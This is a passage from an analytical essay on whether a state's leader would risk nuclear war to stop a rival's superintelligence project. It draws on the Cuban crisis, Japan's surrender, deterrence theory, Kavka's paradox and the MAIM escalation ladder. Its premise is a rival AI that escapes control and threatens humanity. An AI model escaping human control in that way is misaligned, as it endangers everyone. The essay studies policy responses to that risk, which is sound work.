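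Some evidence suggests that Castro also took risks for foreigners. He told the conference that he would have refused the missiles if they had only been meant to defend Cuba, because they made the island look like a Soviet base and damaged the revolution's image in Latin America. He took them to strengthen the whole socialist bloc. He had said much the same to a Soviet official in November 1987. *Fidel Castro, Glasnost, and the Caribbean Crisis* (Shakhnazarov, 1995) reports him saying that Cuba had been "ready to make sacrifices for the Soviet Union". But these are the recollections of a man who felt betrayed by the Soviets, and they make him look generous. In October 1962 he had told the UN secretary-general that the missiles were there to defend Cuba. Even if the later version is true, the foreigners he had in mind shared his cause. He also admitted that he had badly overestimated Soviet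 strength, and said he would have advised caution if he had known the Soviets had only 50 or 60 missiles of their own that could reach the United States.

Castro could only ask for a nuclear war, because Soviet officers controlled the warheads. Khrushchev could have started one but refused. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (January 1963), he praised the Cubans' courage but wrote, "People go to death when there is no other way out." He also claimed to have known, when he sent the missiles, that they might draw his own country into a world war. If so, he had accepted some risk to the Soviet Union for Cuba's sake, though Castro suspected that he mainly wanted a cheap way to catch up with the Americans. Khrushchev gave way when the risk grew large.

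Kennedy's choice was closer than Castro's to the one A's leader faces. He had to decide whether to bomb foreign installations he considered intolerable, knowing that someone might retaliate with nuclear weapons. On 21 October most of his advisers favoured the attack. When Kennedy asked whether it would destroy every missile, the general who would lead it could not rule out that one or two would survive and be fired. McNamara concluded at once that Kennedy would begin with the blockade, because he thought no responsible president would risk even one warhead exploding over an American city. Six days later the Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike and an invasion, and most of the civilian advisers agreed, but Kennedy kept looking for a deal. Waiting was less dangerous than in the AI scenario, because nobody thought that missiles in Cuba would end the human race. But the possible loss of one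 or two cities weighed heavily on Kennedy, and A's leader has to consider a war that would destroy all of A's cities.

### Japan, China and Britain

In August 1945, Japan's leaders had to choose between surrender and the probable ruin of their country. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on the 6th and Nagasaki on the 9th, and the Soviet Union entered the war between the two attacks. The six men who directed Japan's war effort still split evenly over the terms of surrender. All six insisted on keeping the emperor. Three of them, including the army minister, Anami Korechika, also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. They would have fought for these terms on the home islands, in a battle that might have killed millions of Japanese. Admiral Ōnishi Takijirō, the deputy chief of the naval staff, spoke of sacrificing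 twenty million lives in suicide attacks.

Emperor Hirohito broke the tie in favour of surrender. In his broadcast on 15 August he told his subjects that fighting on would lead to the obliteration of the Japanese nation and to the "total extinction of human civilization". Like Castro, he appealed to humanity, but in support of the opposite decision. He too gave up nothing by making the appeal, because surrender was also the best way to save Japan. He had a more personal motive as well. In an account he dictated to his aides in 1946, he recalled fearing that the enemy would capture the sacred regalia that gave the throne its legitimacy. Historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to change his mind.

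The military men who wanted to fight on show that people near the top of a government can value honour above the lives of millions of compatriots. But they were not trying to help anyone outside Japan. They came close to getting their way but failed. Some junior officers attempted a coup on the last night of the war, and Anami killed himself the next morning.

Mao Zedong sounded more willing than any of them to let people die. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he said that if a nuclear war killed half of the world's 2.7 billion people, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist. After some years, the population would be back to 2.7 billion. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Czechoslovakia's leader, Antonín Novotný, was appalled and said that Mao might be ready to lose 300 million of China's 600 million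 people, but Czechoslovakia had only twelve million.

Mao's remarks expose a gap in the condition for striking. He did not value Chinese lives above foreign ones, so in a sense his altruism weight was 1. But he valued all lives so little compared with the victory of socialism that weighing them equally protected nobody. He also reversed the effect of population. For a leader who counts the dead, a large country has more to lose from war than a small one, but Mao counted the survivors, and by that measure China had less to fear than any other country.

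He probably did not mean it. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957 and could not have started such a war, and he had good reason to persuade the Americans that nuclear threats did not frighten him. When a Soviet attack seemed possible in 1969, he was more careful. China's leaders dispersed from Beijing that October, and the government opened talks with Moscow.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade may be the best example of a country making sacrifices for outsiders. In a 1999 article, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that between 1807 and 1867 Britain lost nearly 2% of its national income a year to the campaign, and about 5,000 lives in total. They knew of no moral action for which a modern state had sacrificed more. Most of the people the campaign helped were African, and Britain got little in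 return.

Kaufmann and Pape do not think concern for all humanity explains the campaign. Its core supporters were religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as a sin for which God would punish Britain. They held the balance in a closely divided Parliament, so governments that needed their votes paid for the naval patrols. A country can therefore spend heavily on strangers for decades, even if its leaders have no special love for them. But Britain lost 5,000 people over sixty years, while in the AI scenario A's leader would have to give up almost everyone in the country.

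### What leaders need to stay in power

The British case fits a general theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, assumes that leaders want to keep their jobs. To do so, each needs the support of a winning coalition. In a democracy this is a large share of the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials. A leader can buy the loyalty of a small coalition with money and privileges. This becomes too expensive with a large coalition, so the leader must provide things that benefit everyone, such as security. The theory predicts that democratic leaders will avoid wars they are likely to lose and put more effort into the wars they do fight.

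Foreigners belong to no leader's coalition, so on this theory a leader's altruism weight is zero unless supporters care about foreigners, as the Dissenters did. War with a nuclear-armed rival looks even worse for the leader than for the nation, because it would kill the coalition and end the office. The theory therefore supports the sceptic's view that no superpower would fight to enforce a ban on superintelligence. But it assumes that leaders want office above all, and neither Castro at his anti-aircraft battery nor Anami did.

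Leaders whose interests differ from the nation's can also be too willing to fight. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans studied what happens to leaders who lose wars. Democratic leaders usually just lose office. A highly repressive dictator can often survive a modest defeat by crushing the opposition. Goemans argued that the most dangerous regimes are those in between, which exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it. Their leaders can expect prison, exile or death after a small defeat as well as a large one, so they will risk a larger defeat for even a slim chance of victory. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders kept raising their war aims as their prospects got worse, and in 1917 began the unrestricted submarine warfare that brought the United States into the war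 against them.

The same reasoning applies to a leader who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their rule. The earlier formula for a self-interested leader's threshold was (w − d) / (1 − d), where w is the chance that a strike leads to mutual destruction. If w is 95% and domination is as bad for the nation as losing 30% of its people (d = 0.3), the nation's threshold is 93%. But if the leader expects domination to mean prison or execution, d is about 0.9 for the leader, and the threshold falls to 50%. If w is 90% or less, this leader gains by striking even if the AI is perfectly safe.

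A leader who gambles for resurrection needs some chance of survival, and a strike that made mutual destruction certain would offer none. Castro's request was not such a gamble, because he did not expect a Soviet strike to save him. Goemans's argument also suggests that the two countries leading AI development are not the most likely to gamble, since the United States is an established democracy and China's government is very good at repression. But his evidence comes from wars that were already going badly. A leader who sees a rival about to finish a superintelligence may feel that defeat is near, or may wait and hope, as people often do with a danger they have never experienced.

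### War games and surveys

Leaders rarely face these choices, so researchers have also studied people who imagine facing them. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records of war games that the American government ran between 1958 and 1972. Teams of officials, military officers and outside experts played governments in an invented crisis and debated what to do. Pauly found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They worried about how the other side would respond and doubted that the weapons would do much good. These practical concerns seem to have mattered more than moral ones.

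Pauly's finding is more convincing because the players held back even though they knew nobody would die, which might have made them bolder than real leaders. But their scenarios were Cold War crises, and nobody asked them to destroy their own country for the benefit of others. A player who held back because nuclear weapons seemed useless might also use them if they were the only way to stop something worse, such as an AI catastrophe.

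Ordinary Americans are less restrained. In a survey experiment for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compared their answers. In the story, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, the two countries are at war, and the president has two ways to end it. A ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. A nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version and two million in another. About 56% preferred the strike in the first version and about 48% in the second. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it, even with two million dead.

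These answers imply rough values for the altruism weight, a. Someone who treats the choice as a plain trade of lives prefers the first strike only if they value an Iranian life at less than a fifth of an American one (a below 0.2), and the second only if a is below 0.01. Nearly half of the respondents therefore chose as if a foreigner's life were worth less than a hundredth of a compatriot's. For an American leader with a weight of 0.01, the threshold for accepting certain war was at least 85%.

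That reading is probably too harsh. The Iranians in the story were enemy civilians in a war that Iran had started, and some respondents may have wanted revenge or a quick end to the fighting. An attack on a dangerous AI would mostly save people in countries that had harmed nobody. Also, people who rejected the strike didn't necessarily value Iranians more highly, since many people object to nuclear weapons as such.

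Later studies disagree about how firm these preferences are. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, put similar questions to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that many in all four countries would accept nuclear strikes and large numbers of civilian deaths for a military advantage. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, repeated the Iran experiment with some changes to the questions. Most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and support for the bombing fell when people first had to think about law or ethics. If one extra question can change people's answers, a few days of argument among advisers could also change a president's mind.

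None of these experiments involved AI, and ordinary polls about whether AI is dangerous or moving too fast don't test the trade either. A useful experiment would vary what people are told about how likely the rival's AI is to cause a catastrophe, how likely an attack is to start a nuclear war, and how many people abroad would survive that war. It could also compare officials' answers with the public's, since Pauly's players were more cautious than Sagan and Valentino's respondents.

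### From these cases to AI

None of these leaders knowingly gave up a country that could have survived in order to save people outside it. This is weak evidence that no leader would, because hardly any have had the opportunity. Those who came closest believed their country was already lost, or put honour or a cause ahead of their compatriots' lives. Britain made real sacrifices for strangers, but they never threatened its survival. I would guess that an altruism weight of 0.1 is high for a head of government making a decision of this size and that about 0.01 is more typical, but the evidence can't rule out either.

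Honour and ideology could still lead to an attack on a rival's AI, but only if the leader sees an enemy to fight. Castro had expected American troops for eighteen months and could picture them landing. An AI that might escape control in a rival's data centre is much harder to resent, and the warning about it would come from experts who disagree with one another. A leader ready to risk everything would more likely be thinking of the rival government than of the AI, as Rendall and colleagues also expect.

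The Cuban case also shows that a leader can be badly wrong about whether the country is doomed. When Castro told Alekseev that an attack was 95% certain, Khrushchev had already sent Kennedy the offer that became the basis of the settlement. Castro heard about the agreement on the radio the next day.

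## Whether a leader may trade citizens' lives for humanity's

In October 1962 Castro was prepared to sacrifice himself and about seven million Cubans, whom he had not asked. A leader who refuses to do the same is not necessarily selfish. People admire someone who runs into a burning house to save strangers, but they would not admire a babysitter who sent the children in. The leader of country A is much like the babysitter, because almost all the lives at stake belong to other people, who expect the leader to protect them.

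A leader's decisions are therefore a poor guide to how much the leader cares about foreigners. Someone who would die for humanity as a private person might, out of duty to their citizens, act in office as though the altruism weight were zero. Whether leaders have such a duty, and how far it goes, depends on what states are for.

### The state as its citizens' agent

Many people think of a state as an association that its members maintain for mutual advantage. On this view, officials are the members' agents, as a lawyer is a client's, and may be generous only with their own property. The philosopher Allen Buchanan called this the discretionary association view and attacked it in a 1999 article about whether a government can justify a humanitarian war to its own citizens.

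*In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan 2009) sets out Buchanan's argument against such theories. In the simpler version, a state must always act in its citizens' best interests, and in the democratic version it must do what they collectively want. Either way, there would be nothing wrong with a world in which every state refused on principle to fight for foreigners. But most people think that states sometimes have a duty to stop a genocide abroad. If they do, states must sometimes aim to help foreigners, and both versions are false. Buchanan thought that everyone has a natural duty to help bring all people under just institutions, and that citizens can properly use their state to do this if the sacrifice is reasonable.

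Arvan replies that Buchanan misdescribes the view's best-known defenders, John Locke and John Rawls. Locke thought that people have a duty to protect the rights of all humankind before they form a state, and that they keep it afterwards. He even thought a starving person has a right to "so much of another's plenty as will keep him from extreme want". Rawls thought that a state must promote basic human rights everywhere to be legitimate to outsiders, and must meet much higher standards to be legitimate to its own members. On both accounts, a state may put its citizens first once it has met its duties to everyone else.

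This seems right, and it makes the agent view much more plausible, since a lawyer may not poison the neighbours for a client's benefit either. But it gives A's leader little reason to attack. Locke's starving man has a claim to other people's surplus, but not to their lives. Buchanan's natural duty also requires only a reasonable sacrifice, and his examples are wars in which the intervening country lost some soldiers and some money. Someone can agree with everything he says about genocide and still deny that a country must accept its own destruction to save the rest of the world.

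In *Is Unilateral Intervention Always Unethical?*, Dobos (2013) offers a test that is easier to apply. A humanitarian war is legitimate at home if the citizens have a moral duty to bear its burden, because the government is then only making them do what they ought to do anyway. Otherwise, it is forcing them into a sacrifice they have a right to refuse. Dobos adds that the United Nations can sometimes make a war legitimate by dividing the burden among many countries, so that each bears only the share it has a duty to bear. That wouldn't help A, because B's missiles would land on A no matter who had approved the attack.

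### Sovereigns as trustees of humanity

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti rejects the idea that governments answer only to their own people. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares the sovereign state of the past to a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He likens today's state to a small flat in a crowded high-rise, where two hundred families have no way out and what one family does affects all the others.

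In a post for an *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he summarises three reasons for regarding each government as a trustee for everyone its decisions affect. First, people cannot control their own lives if foreign governments shape those lives without listening to them. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government owes foreigners a justification for treating them differently from its own citizens. Third, the Earth belongs to everyone, so a state must be able to explain why it keeps a part for itself.

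The resulting duties are fairly modest. Governments must consider foreigners' interests, give them a voice in decisions that affect them, and accommodate them when their own country loses nothing by it. In a catastrophe, governments may have to accept some losses. They can still have good reasons to put their own citizens first. Benvenisti also says that trusteeship limits what powerful states may do and does not entitle them to intervene in other countries, partly because colonial powers so often claimed to act for humanity.

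In the scenario, his theory counts more heavily against B than in favour of an attack by A. B is risking everyone's lives without giving people in other countries a say, but it doesn't follow that A may destroy both countries to stop it.

The idea has gained some legal recognition. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in discussing fairness between generations in its 2025 opinion on climate change. Benvenisti argues in *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) that the opinion supports his rejection of the view that governments are responsible only to their own citizens. The opinion could also strengthen the claim that governments owe something to future people, but it concerns greenhouse gases and falls far short of establishing a duty to fight a nuclear war.

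A leader could hold a stronger view than Benvenisti's and give everyone on Earth equal weight. This is the impartial leader from the earlier strike condition, who would accept certain war at a p of about 21% if nobody outside the two countries died. Even this leader faces an awkward question about trusteeship, because A's citizens are part of humanity too, and a trustee with several beneficiaries can't normally ruin one to enrich the rest.

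### Citizens who would die anyway

If B's AI is certain to kill everyone, a loyal agent might, like Yudkowsky's allied leaders, attack for the citizens' own sake, since waiting would give them only a few more months to live. A trustee of humanity would have the same reason to attack, and would also be acting for billions of other people.

The citizens may still lose something. Most people would forbid a surgeon to kill a patient with a week to live, even if the patient's organs would save five others, so people who are about to die still have a claim not to be killed. But the surgeon needs the patient's organs, whereas A gains nothing from its citizens' deaths. A bombs the data centres to stop the AI and would prefer that B did not respond.

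Now suppose p is 30%, so that A's citizens would probably survive if their leader did nothing. The attack takes away that chance. For an American leader facing China, with war certain and nobody dying elsewhere, the figures change as follows.

| | p = 95% | p = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additional expected American deaths if the leader attacks | 17 million | 238 million |
| Expected lives saved outside the two countries | 6.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
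| Outsiders saved for each additional American death | 360 | 8 |

As p falls, the citizens give up more and the rest of the world gains less. Most moral traditions treat dying for strangers as heroic and don't demand it of anyone, even if eight lives would be saved for each one lost. By Dobos's test, a leader who imposed it on 340 million people would wrong them. Benvenisti's duty to accept burdens in a catastrophe could justify great expense, and perhaps some risk of war, but he allows governments to put their citizens first, and that priority would mean little if it didn't cover their survival. Only a strictly impartial leader has a clear case for attacking, and famine could remove it. If the war killed a fifth of the people elsewhere, more people would die than the attack could be expected to save.

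### The rival's citizens

B's citizens have the strongest complaint. A's leader at least holds office on behalf of A's people, but B's people never gave that leader any authority over them. Most of them have no part in building the AI, and many may not know about it.

Self-defence doesn't easily justify killing B's citizens. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases the right of self-defence on the principle that if people, by their own wrongdoing, knowingly force someone else to choose between harming them and suffering harm, it is fair that the harm should fall on the wrongdoers. B's leaders and some of its engineers may fit this description, but its children don't.

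*Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) describes two traditional rules for fighting a just war. An act's expected good must outweigh its expected harm, and nobody may intentionally kill non-combatants. A nuclear strike on B's cities would violate the second rule, but a conventional air raid on a data centre could satisfy it, because A would foresee some civilian deaths without intending them.

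This matters because A's attack and A's retaliation are separate decisions. By the time A fires back at B, the data centres are gone, so retaliating saves nobody from the AI, though it might destroy some missiles that B has yet to fire. A leader acting for humanity would bomb the data centres and then not fire back if B retaliated. For an impartial American leader, holding back lowers the threshold for attacking from 21% to about 4%, because the sacrifice no longer includes 1.4 billion Chinese people. Holding back would also put much less soot into the air.

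But if B knew that A would not fire back, B would have less reason to hold back its own missiles. A's leader may therefore need to threaten a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out.

### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) describes this predicament in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagines a nation, N, whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. N is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

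Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives it four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible injustice. Second, the intention would very likely prevent it. Third, the threatened harm is smaller than the harm it prevents or about the same size. Fourth, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. Kavka expects such situations to be rare because bluffing usually has a good chance of working, but he notes that writers on nuclear strategy often say only a sincere threat will deter.

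Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle. A man who plans to shoot his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. But N has no wish to retaliate and forms the intention only so that it will never have to act on it. The intention affects the enemy's behaviour whether or not N ever acts, and Kavka thinks those effects should count. When they include preventing a disaster, with only a small risk of doing something evil, it is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

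Another paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't sincerely intend to do something they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. Such a leader can make the threat sincere only by becoming a worse person, for example one who values revenge above innocent lives. A further paradox is that it might therefore be right for good leaders to corrupt themselves, and wrong for partly corrupt leaders to reform. Kavka observes that we would probably most admire a leader who tried to become corrupt in this way and failed.

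A's threat to bomb the data centres differs from its threat to fire back, because the bombing would still do some good after the threat had failed. If p is high enough to justify the attack, intending to attack is also right, and there is no paradox. David Lewis, who sided with Kavka, stressed in *Devil's Bargains* that many cases of deterrence are not paradoxical. This one becomes paradoxical when p is high enough to justify the threat but too low to justify the attack. For an impartial leader, that means p below about 21%. For a strict agent of the citizens, it means almost any p short of certainty, if war is sure to follow.

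### Risk instead of intention

One way to escape the paradox is to keep the Wrongful Intentions Principle and condemn the threat along with the act. McMahan doesn't think this works, though he believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. If the ban on wrongful intentions is absolute, then successfully deterring a nuclear war is as wrong as fighting one, which hardly anyone believes. America's Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill innocent people but still accepted deterrence under strict conditions. If the ban is not absolute, good enough consequences can override it.

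He compares two imaginary countries. Sinceria's leaders fully intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have moral scruples and have deliberately not decided whether they would, and their enemies sense this. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons, even though only Sinceria has the forbidden intention.

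McMahan concludes that the wrong is risking the evil act, and that the intention matters mainly because it affects the risk. This is the most convincing reply to Kavka, and it makes the first paradox much less puzzling. A leader should weigh the chance that the threat ends in mass killing against the danger it removes.

Suppose again that p is 30%. A threatens to bomb the data centres and means it. The threat has a 90% chance of making B stop, and if it fails, a war will destroy both countries. People in A and B then face a 10% chance of death instead of 30%, and people elsewhere face almost none, provided the war doesn't cause a famine. Everyone is safer, including B's citizens, so an agent of A's people and a trustee of humanity could both make the threat. If the threat fails, only the trustee still has a reason to carry it out. A threat with less than a 70% chance of working would make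 A's citizens less safe than doing nothing. This example doesn't address how a leader could make the threat believable.

### Consent, secrecy and doubt about p

Consent could change what an agent may do. If A's citizens voted to risk their lives for humanity, their leader would no longer be giving away what belonged to others. On the democratic version of the agent view, that might be enough to permit the sacrifice. In a later chapter, also called *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, Buchanan accepts that a state's primary duty is to its own citizens, and argues that wars fought for foreigners need special institutions to authorise them. But a majority can't volunteer the lives of children or of people who voted no. A government can choose to send only volunteers to a distant humanitarian war, whereas B's missiles would kill everyone.

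A vote in A does even less to justify killing B's citizens. McMahan thinks it is wrong for people in a democracy to support a policy that risks mass murder in their name, unless abandoning it would be much worse. By that reasoning, A's citizens would share responsibility for any slaughter in B if they voted for the attack. If the leader is a trustee of humanity, people in other countries should also have a say, since some of them would starve.

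Some philosophers appeal to the consent people would give if they didn't know who in the world they were. Someone who could turn out to be anyone on Earth, and who cared only about surviving, would make the same choice as the impartial leader. This is a good argument for impartiality, but it doesn't show that A's citizens consent. They know where they live, and at a p of 30% most of them could reasonably refuse.

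Secrecy makes real consent harder to get. Voters couldn't check the evidence about B's AI, because it would come largely from spies. A bluff would suit A's citizens best, because if it failed they would face only the original danger, but it too has to be secret. McMahan points out that politicians can't campaign on a promise to bluff. The officers who would launch the weapons must also believe the threat and be ready to obey. A leader who bluffs for the citizens' sake therefore has to deceive them, so they believe they are supporting a policy that could end in mass killing.

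Doubt about p matters most to a leader who acts only as the citizens' agent. If war is certain, such a leader needs to be sure that the citizens are doomed, as Castro wrongly was. An impartial leader can tolerate a lot of doubt, because any estimate of p from 40% to 90% leads to the same decision if few people outside the two countries would die. Doubt about p also weakens Kavka's argument, because his definition requires the defender's beliefs to be correct as well as reasonable. A leader who overestimates p may threaten war to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

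Dobos argues that a government needs solid grounds for its claims before it goes to war, and that international approval can help provide them. He cites the war in Bosnia, where some reports put the deaths by 1992 at more than 200,000 and one critic put the total between 25,000 and 60,000. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so A would never get formal approval. Dobos thinks a state may sometimes act after the UN has refused, but A would still need someone else to check its estimate of p. Neutral countries are the obvious choice, but they would have reason to exaggerate the danger, since an attack that harmed A and B might save them.

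## Threats that a leader would not want to carry out

If B believed that A would bomb its data centres, B might well stop, and A's leader would never have to choose between A's citizens and the rest of humanity. Making B believe it is the hard part. The United States had the same problem during the Cold War, when it promised to defend Western Europe at the risk of its own cities. Strategists spent decades trying to make that promise believable, and their solutions did not rely on American altruism.

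### Why B can ignore the threat

The sceptic's objection to an enforced ban was that no country would carry out the threat behind it. Suppose p is 30% and any attack is certain to start a nuclear war. If B ignores A's threat, a leader who serves only A's citizens does nothing, because waiting leaves them a 70% chance of survival. B foresees this and carries on. A's leader, knowing that B will do so, has no reason to make the threat.

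B can't be certain that A will back down, however, because leaders sometimes act out of anger or misjudge the risks. If B thinks its AI is safe and values it a tenth as much as its own survival, it does better to stop when it sees more than a 9% chance that A will attack. If B values the AI half as much as its survival, the figure is 33%. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, similarly wrote in his memoirs that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel safe. He didn't mean the numbers literally, but an enemy with a lot to lose does need less convincing than an ally.

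A's task is harder than America's was. A Soviet invasion would have been easy to recognize because tanks would have crossed a border, while B's project looks like ordinary business. America also wanted to keep the Soviet Union from starting something, whereas A wants B to abandon a project already under way. The economist Thomas Schelling called the second kind of demand compellence. He thought it usually harder than deterrence, because the target has to give in visibly and the side making the threat has to set a deadline and then act. A would therefore do better to make its threat before B has invested much.

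### New York for Paris

In 1949 the United States promised to treat an armed attack on its European allies as an attack on itself. The promise carried fairly little risk at first, because the Soviet Union could hardly reach American cities. That changed after August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a missile with intercontinental range. When Kennedy visited Paris in 1961, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

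In 1961, de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Paris. France had tested its own atomic bomb the year before. A French president would not need to care about foreigners to retaliate for an attack on Paris. An independent arsenal gives that decision to the country under attack, so the threat depends on self-interest rather than altruism.

B's AI threatens A's own citizens, as a Soviet strike threatened France's. But a Soviet strike would have left France with little more to lose, while A's citizens will probably survive B's AI if p is 30%.

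Henry Kissinger took de Gaulle's side in a speech in Brussels on 1 September 1979, more than two years after leaving office as secretary of state. He said Europeans should stop asking for "strategic assurances that we cannot possibly mean". If the Americans did mean them, he said, they should not want to carry them out, because that would risk destroying civilisation. He admitted he had given such assurances himself. He thought it absurd to base the West's strategy on a threat of mutual suicide, and he wanted weapons that a president could use against military targets without inviting the destruction of American cities. That December, NATO agreed to put 572 American medium-range missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them.

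Kissinger's remedy makes the threatened act less harmful to the country making the threat, so carrying it out takes less altruism. It works only if the enemy also limits its response, and many critics doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited once it began. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, but it may never have wanted to, so this doesn't settle who was right.

### Soldiers abroad and threats left to chance

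The United States also kept hundreds of thousands of troops in Europe. About 7,000 of them were in West Berlin, where they could not have held off a Soviet attack. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what such a small force could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." A president who might have abandoned Berliners would have found it much harder to ignore thousands of dead Americans.

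A leader who counted only lives would still not sacrifice the nation over the loss of a garrison. The troops deter attack by giving the president other reasons to fight, such as anger, honour and pressure from voters. But the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces deter poorly, because an attacker can take what it wants before reinforcements arrive.

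A has no obvious equivalent. If A's citizens lived beside B's data centres, A would only be more reluctant to bomb the centres. An AI accident that killed some of A's people might provoke the same anger as the deaths of soldiers, but A can't arrange such an accident in advance.

Schelling's more general solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war may still be willing to do something that could lead to one by accident, such as putting forces on alert or sending warships close to the enemy's. Similarly, if two climbers are roped together, neither can believably threaten to jump off a cliff, but either can believably threaten to move closer to a crumbling edge. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba worked partly this way, because an incident at sea could have escalated.

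Such a threat is easier to believe because even a purely self-interested leader could have reason to carry it out. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that p is 30%, and that A can take a step with a 5% chance of causing mutual destruction and, if there is no war, a 50% chance of making B stop. A purely self-interested leader would take the step because it reduces the danger to A's citizens from 30% to 19%. It would be worth taking even if it had only a 13% chance of making B stop.

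Leaving war to chance makes altruism less necessary, because it divides a sacrifice that no leader would choose into smaller risks that many would accept. But the risks add up, and seven such steps carry a total 30% chance of war, equal to p. Each step can look worthwhile on its own because the earlier risks are already in the past, so a leader could end up exposing A to as much danger from war as the AI had posed. B can use the same tactic, and will hold out longer if it puts p at 2% and sees A's fear as an excuse to keep B weak.

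### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. A commander would open the letter only if an attack had destroyed the British government. The prime minister can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to use their own judgement or to join an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

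Britain's letters of last resort are meant for the moment when a suicidal threat usually fails, when someone has to decide whether to carry it out. By the time a submarine commander opens one, the country has been destroyed and the prime minister is probably dead, so backing down would save very little. The threat relies on naval discipline and on the enemy not knowing what the letters say, and it doesn't require anyone to be altruistic.

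Because of that ignorance, a prime minister can also partly escape Kavka's paradox. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill millions in revenge can order the commanders to hold fire, and the letter will deter as well as any other unless its contents leak. Prime ministers' public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they wrote. James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, said later that he would have used the weapons if it had become necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Theresa May answered "Yes" in 2016 when an MP asked whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people.

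Similar letters would do little to convince B that A will bomb B's data centres, because A's leader would have to make that decision while A still had everything to lose. But they could make B more hesitant to answer a raid with nuclear weapons, since B could expect A to retaliate even if B had killed A's leader. This would lower w, the chance that an attack ends in mutual destruction.

Political scientists have noticed the same effect between real nuclear powers and call it the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days in May 2025. Neither country used a nuclear weapon in either conflict. This suggests that a limited attack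 on a nuclear power is not certain to bring nuclear retaliation, though two conflicts can't show that the risk was small.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which relies on limited attacks of this kind. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

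*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dominate every other country. States will therefore sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival this power, and since large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt, each side will expect an attempt at dominance to fail. In the paper's view, the leading AI powers are already in this position, and governments should work to make it more stable.

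"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible government responses to a rival's AI project. The first steps are spying and covert interference with the project, followed by open cyberattacks. Next come physical attacks on data centres, which the paper calls "likely unnecessary", and then wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, by comparison, became known for its suggestion of airstrikes on data centres.

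The lower rungs change the calculation for A's leader. The next table uses the same method used to calculate the earlier thresholds for an American leader facing China, and assumes that nobody outside the two countries dies. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

| Response | Chance of mutual destruction | Chance of stopping the AI if there is no war | Threshold if a = 0 | Threshold if a = 0.1 |
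| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert interference | 1% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Open cyberattack | 5% | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| Conventional strike on data centres | 50% | 80% | 56% | 24% |
| Nuclear strike on buried sites | 95% | 90% | 95% | 41% |

If p is 30%, a leader who cares nothing for foreigners will still use either of the first two responses. Altruism changes the threshold for covert interference by only three percentage points, but it changes the threshold for a nuclear strike by 54. A threat to interfere covertly is therefore easy to believe, because the leader would want to carry it out.

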